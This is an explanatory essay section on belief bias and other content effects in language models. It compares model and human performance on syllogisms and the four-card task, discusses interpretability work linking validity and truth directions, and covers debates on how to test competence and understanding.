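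A model with belief bias lets its knowledge of whether a conclusion is true affect its judgment of whether the argument is valid. That knowledge should make no difference, so the bias is not evidence of good reasoning. A model that accepted every true conclusion and rejected every false one, whatever the premises, would have the strongest possible belief bias and no grasp of logic. To show that it can reason, a model must also respond to the form of an argument.

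### Content effects in three reasoning tasks

Belief bias is one kind of content effect, a change in reasoning caused by what a problem is about when its logical form stays the same. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) reports tests for these effects in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The published version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), covers five models and 985 people. The researchers wrote new problems so that the models could not rely on memorised ones.

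The easiest task was to complete a comparison such as "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are…" with "smaller than seas" or "bigger than seas". Other versions contradicted what people know ("If seas are smaller than puddles…") or used invented words. In 2022, Chinchilla did better than chance only when the right answer was also true in the real world. Five solved examples with invented words brought it close to perfect on all versions. For the 2024 study, the researchers added instructions and showed both possible answers in the prompt, and the content then had no significant effect on the performance of the people or any of the models. The bias found in 2022 therefore depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

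The second task was to judge whether a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, is valid. The researchers wrote twelve sets of four arguments. Each set used the same three things, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, and combined valid and invalid forms with believable and unbelievable conclusions. The regressions in the 2024 study imply these accuracies for three of the models:

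| % correct | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75 | 44 |
| PaLM 2-M | 85 | 27 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92 | 50 |

Guessing would give 50%. All five models and the human participants had a significant belief bias. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted about 90% of arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid, but paid more attention to logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. The 2024 participants and three of the models also responded to logic differently depending on whether the conclusion was believable, but Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M did not.

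The third task was the four-card problem that GPT-3 answered differently when the cards changed places. One realistic version has the rule that clients who go skydiving must have a parachute, and cards that show "skydiving", "mountain biking", "parachute" and "wetsuit". The right cards to turn over are "skydiving" and "wetsuit", because only those clients could be breaking the rule. An arbitrary version has the rule that cards with a plural word must also have a positive emotion. For a typical rule of each kind, the regressions give:

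| % correct | Arbitrary rule | Realistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered quickly | 8 | 12 |
| People who took longer | 16 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11 | 73 |
| PaLM 2-L | 13 | 88 |

Choosing two cards at random would give the right answer 17% of the time. The content effect was much larger in these models than in the people, and was not significant in people who answered quickly. But these participants did unusually badly. In earlier studies, the vast majority of people solved a version about checking the ages of drinkers.

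The models also made different mistakes. People who get the problem wrong mostly choose the two cards that the rule mentions, here "skydiving" and "parachute". The models were much more likely than people to choose a card like "mountain biking", which can't break the rule. Counting only right answers would have shown that realistic rules help both people and models, but it would not have revealed this difference.

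The problems were new, so the models can't simply have recalled people's answers. They could still have learned a general habit of reasoning from human text, and Lampinen and colleagues say their experiments can't identify which parts of the training data produced the effects.

### Belief bias in stronger models

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 newer models on 40 syllogisms. Each syllogism had four versions: the original, one with the premises in reverse order, one with invented words, and one with both changes. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when belief and logic agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. Twelve models had a positive score and two had a negative one. The average was 10.8 percentage points.

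Many of these scores are misleading because the researchers counted every conclusion with invented words as unbelievable. Going by the published totals, 64 of the 82 problems in the "agree" group are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that called every argument invalid would be right on 78% of the first group and 26% of the second, so its belief bias score would be 52 points even though believability had no effect on its answers.

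This probably explains most of the highest score, 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. It also explains the lowest score, −13.7 points for Gemma 3 27B, which accepted 93% of the valid arguments and more than half of the invalid ones. If content had not affected Gemma's answers, those rates would have produced a score of about −25, so Gemma probably has an ordinary belief bias hidden by a tendency to answer "valid".

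The results for the best models don't have this problem, because they made hardly any mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 all judged at least 99% of the arguments correctly and had scores below 2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions of 99% of the syllogisms. These models also learned from human text, so learning from it doesn't have to leave a model with people's belief bias.

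### Belief bias inside the model

In Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, the researchers looked for the source of the bias in the activations of ten Qwen and Gemma models. They used 1,280 syllogisms and this score:

content effect = ½ × [(valid, plausible − valid, implausible) + (invalid, implausible − invalid, plausible)]

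Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 60.9% of those with implausible ones. For invalid arguments, it was correct on 67.5% with plausible conclusions and 98.0% with implausible ones. The content effect is the average of these two gaps, 39.1 and 30.5 points, which is 34.8 points. A model that called every argument invalid would score zero, so this measure avoids the problem with the other study's score.

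These figures also show that the model responded to logic. When the conclusions were plausible, it accepted 100% of the valid arguments and 32.5% of the invalid ones. When they were implausible, it accepted 61% of the valid arguments and 2% of the invalid ones.

The researchers then compared the model's activations when it called arguments valid and when it called them invalid. They used the average difference as a direction for validity, and found a direction for truth the same way from the model's judgments of single statements. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in their two main models, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between validity and two unrelated concepts ranged from −0.17 to 0.13. Pushing the activations along the truth direction could change a model's judgment of whether an argument was valid, and pushing them along the validity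 direction could change its judgment of whether a statement was true.

Across models and prompts, the content effect was larger when the two directions overlapped more. But the overlap can't be the whole explanation, because it stayed about the same when written reasoning cut the content effect to 9.6 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 to 1.4 in Qwen3-14B.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by pushing activations away from the pattern for judging truth and towards the pattern for judging validity. At the best layer they found, this cut Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 34.8 to 7.2 points but raised its overall accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. Its accuracy on arguments where belief and logic agree must therefore have fallen, from 99% to roughly 86%, so the intervention removed much of the help that plausibility had given the model as well as the harm.

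The researchers suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises and therefore true conclusions. Suppose that 95% of the valid arguments in the text have true conclusions, but only 60% of the invalid ones do. A model that can't follow the logic, and starts with even odds, should then estimate the chance that an argument is valid as

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) = 61% if the conclusion is true

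0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40) = 11% if the conclusion is false

If a model learned from human text that true conclusions are a sign of a good argument, it would have a belief bias without having copied anybody's mistake. People could learn the same thing from the arguments they meet. The usual contrast between imitation and independent reasoning therefore doesn't describe this case well.

A direct test would be to train models on text about an invented world with its own facts and no human errors. Some models would see mostly valid arguments with true conclusions, while others would see many valid arguments with false conclusions. If only the first group developed a belief bias, the conjecture would be right for those models, since they would have developed the bias without copying people's mistakes.

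### The Brown study of rule learning

The Herald's article on the Brown work mentions belief bias only in passing, though it has led some readers to connect that work with the bias. The article describes belief bias as keeping existing beliefs despite contrary evidence, which is different from judging an argument by its conclusion. It appears to report on *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), which tested how people and models learn rules from examples.

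In the original experiment, people saw small sets of shapes and had to work out the meaning of an invented adjective such as "wudsy". It might mean "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in the set". After each set, they learned which objects the word described. The language models received the same objects as text. The researchers compared how the models and people learned, including the order in which they mastered rules and the mistakes they made.

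The language models fitted human behaviour at least as well as the best earlier models of this task, which are programs that search for combinations of logical building blocks, such as "and", "or" and "not", that fit the evidence. The language models also made different predictions from those programs about which rules people infer, so they were probably not just using the same method.

The objects and rules are unlikely to resemble anything in the training text, so a model can't easily copy people's answers. This makes the study better evidence of shared principles than a match on the Linda problem would be. Russin's objection still applies, because a model could have learned from human text how people usually form and revise guesses.

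### Different explanations for different biases

No single explanation covers all the results. Shared pressures best explain primacy in recall, since small models trained on random lists developed it without any human text. Disrupting the attention sinks weakened both primacy and memory, as this explanation predicts.

Simple copying explains reversed biases least well, such as the reversed framing effect in Kraishan's seven models. It better explains the amplified omission bias in moral dilemmas, which could be a human tendency that training exaggerated. But the amplified bias is absent from the base version of Llama, so the original training text can't be the only cause.

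Content effects fit more than one explanation. They persist on new problems, which rules out memorised answers, and the conjecture about true conclusions could explain why models and people develop the same bias. But the errors in the card task suggest that models and people can both benefit from a realistic rule while working through the problem differently.

### Failures that no person would make

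*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) argues that a mistake humans wouldn't make is often not good evidence that a model lacks understanding. The paper separates performance, which is how well a system does on a test, from competence, which is its capacity to meet the standard under fair conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student may do badly because of nerves.

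"Auxiliary oversight" means ignoring the possibility that a model failed a test for some reason other than a lack of competence. For example, asking a model which is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", tests whether it can answer questions about grammar as well as whether it knows the rule. Comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences avoids the extra demand and often gives better results.

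Unequal test conditions can distort a comparison between people and models. In one study, people who had received instructions, training and feedback did better on sentences with several nested clauses than models that had received only the test. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also be unable to do enough computation before it answers. A transformer that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of processing, so it may not be able to solve a problem with many steps until it can write them down. For example, belief bias falls when models write out their reasoning. Finally, one process in a model can interfere with another. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes evidence of a circuit for syllogisms that works regardless of content, but that a model's knowledge of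 the world can override. Loo and colleagues make a similar point about people, whose belief bias may also come from interference rather than a lack of logical ability.

Chinchilla's results on syllogisms show why the distinction matters. In the 2022 study, its judgments of complete arguments depended mostly on whether the conclusion was believable. But when it had to choose a valid conclusion from all the possible ones, it was right 70–80% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and believability made little difference. People are also less biased when they compare arguments than when they judge one at a time. Someone who saw only the first test would have underestimated the model's ability.

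This reasoning can excuse any failure, because every test has some feature to blame. It is convincing only if someone names the feature, removes it and finds that the failure disappears, as happened with the nested sentences. In another dispute, models that could solve analogies such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" did much worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, while defenders blamed the need to count positions in the new alphabet. Researchers could test the defenders' explanation by giving the models a reliable way to count but no help with the analogy.

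A harder objection is that if a model's knowledge regularly overrides its logic, its competence is fragile rather than hidden. Millière and Rathkopf answer that the competent circuit exists and that researchers can isolate it from whatever suppresses it. That matters to someone trying to improve the model, who may only need to weaken the interference rather than teach logic from scratch, but it matters less to someone who needs reliable verdicts, because the answer is wrong either way.

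The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks competence if it solves a problem differently from people. A model that learned a general method of addition that no person uses would still be able to add. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point but not as a requirement, though critics might reply that it is the natural standard because it is the only clear example of thinking with language. Competence depends on how general the method is, which researchers can check by changing the problems.

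A model can also differ from people by doing too well. Centaur can recall 256 digits, far more than most people can, so it is a bad model of human memory even though it remembers well.

### Whether "real understanding" can be tested

A model's training to predict the next token doesn't show that it can do nothing else, because predicting text well may require other abilities. People who deny that a model understands often point to its training, and Millière and Buckner call one version of this argument the redescription fallacy. It concludes that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them. No one would conclude that people are unable to reason from the fact that their neurons only pass signals to one another.

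Gilestro has a more general objection to Floridi's argument. As he reconstructs it, intelligence requires working with meanings, and language models work only with the form of text, so they lack intelligence. Anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion, whatever a model does. Gilestro would withdraw his objection if Floridi or a supporter named an observation that could show the second premise to be false.

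He asks sceptics to say what would change their minds and sets three conditions. The answer has to describe a test that someone could run, apply the same standard to people and animals, and stay fixed once the results are in.

A sceptic might say that a model understands validity only if its verdicts depend on the form of an argument and never on its content. This test is clear, and Gemini 2.5 Flash comes close to passing it. But people in the 1983 experiment would fail it badly, so applying it would hold models to a higher standard than people. A sceptic could instead require better than chance performance when belief and logic conflict. Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M fail that test and Gemini passes, but success would show competence with syllogisms, not general understanding.

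Gilestro's argument is stronger as a rule for debate than as evidence about models. He limits his claims to intelligence in the sense of flexible success in many environments, and leaves open whether models are conscious or whether their words connect to the world as people's do. His rule also requires people who credit a model with understanding because it shares a human bias to say what result would count against their view. For a bias such as favouring option A, it is hard to see what a positive result would have shown.

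### Prediction and explanation

Even a model that matched people on every test might not explain their behavior. Bowers and colleagues raised this objection to Centaur, and it applies to any system that researchers judge only by how well its answers match people's. An explanation should also help us predict what would happen if conditions were different. A tide table compiled from past records can predict high water accurately, but because it leaves out the moon, we couldn't use it to work out what would happen if the moon were closer.

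Loo and colleagues reply that a language model deserves attention as a rival theory if it fits people at least as well as earlier models of rule learning and works differently from them. Those earlier models could fit human behaviour, but researchers had to build the logical concepts into them. A language model acquires its abilities through training, so it offers an account of how people could learn such concepts as well as how they use them.

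Replacing one system nobody understands with another can still be useful, because researchers can do things to a language model that they can't do to a person. They can retrain it on different text, record all its activations and change them one layer at a time. The work on validity and truth did part of this and produced a specific proposal about where belief bias comes from, which a good fit to data alone would not have provided.

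This explanation is still a proposal about Qwen and Gemma. To explain people as well, it would have to predict something about them that researchers didn't already know. If people learn to trust true conclusions because most good arguments have them, practising with valid arguments from false premises should reduce their belief bias. More educated people do tend to reason better logically, but Lampinen and colleagues warn that people who stay in education may have reasoned better to begin with. A fairer test would randomly assign students to practise with either sound arguments or valid arguments with absurd conclusions, then give both groups the same new syllogisms.
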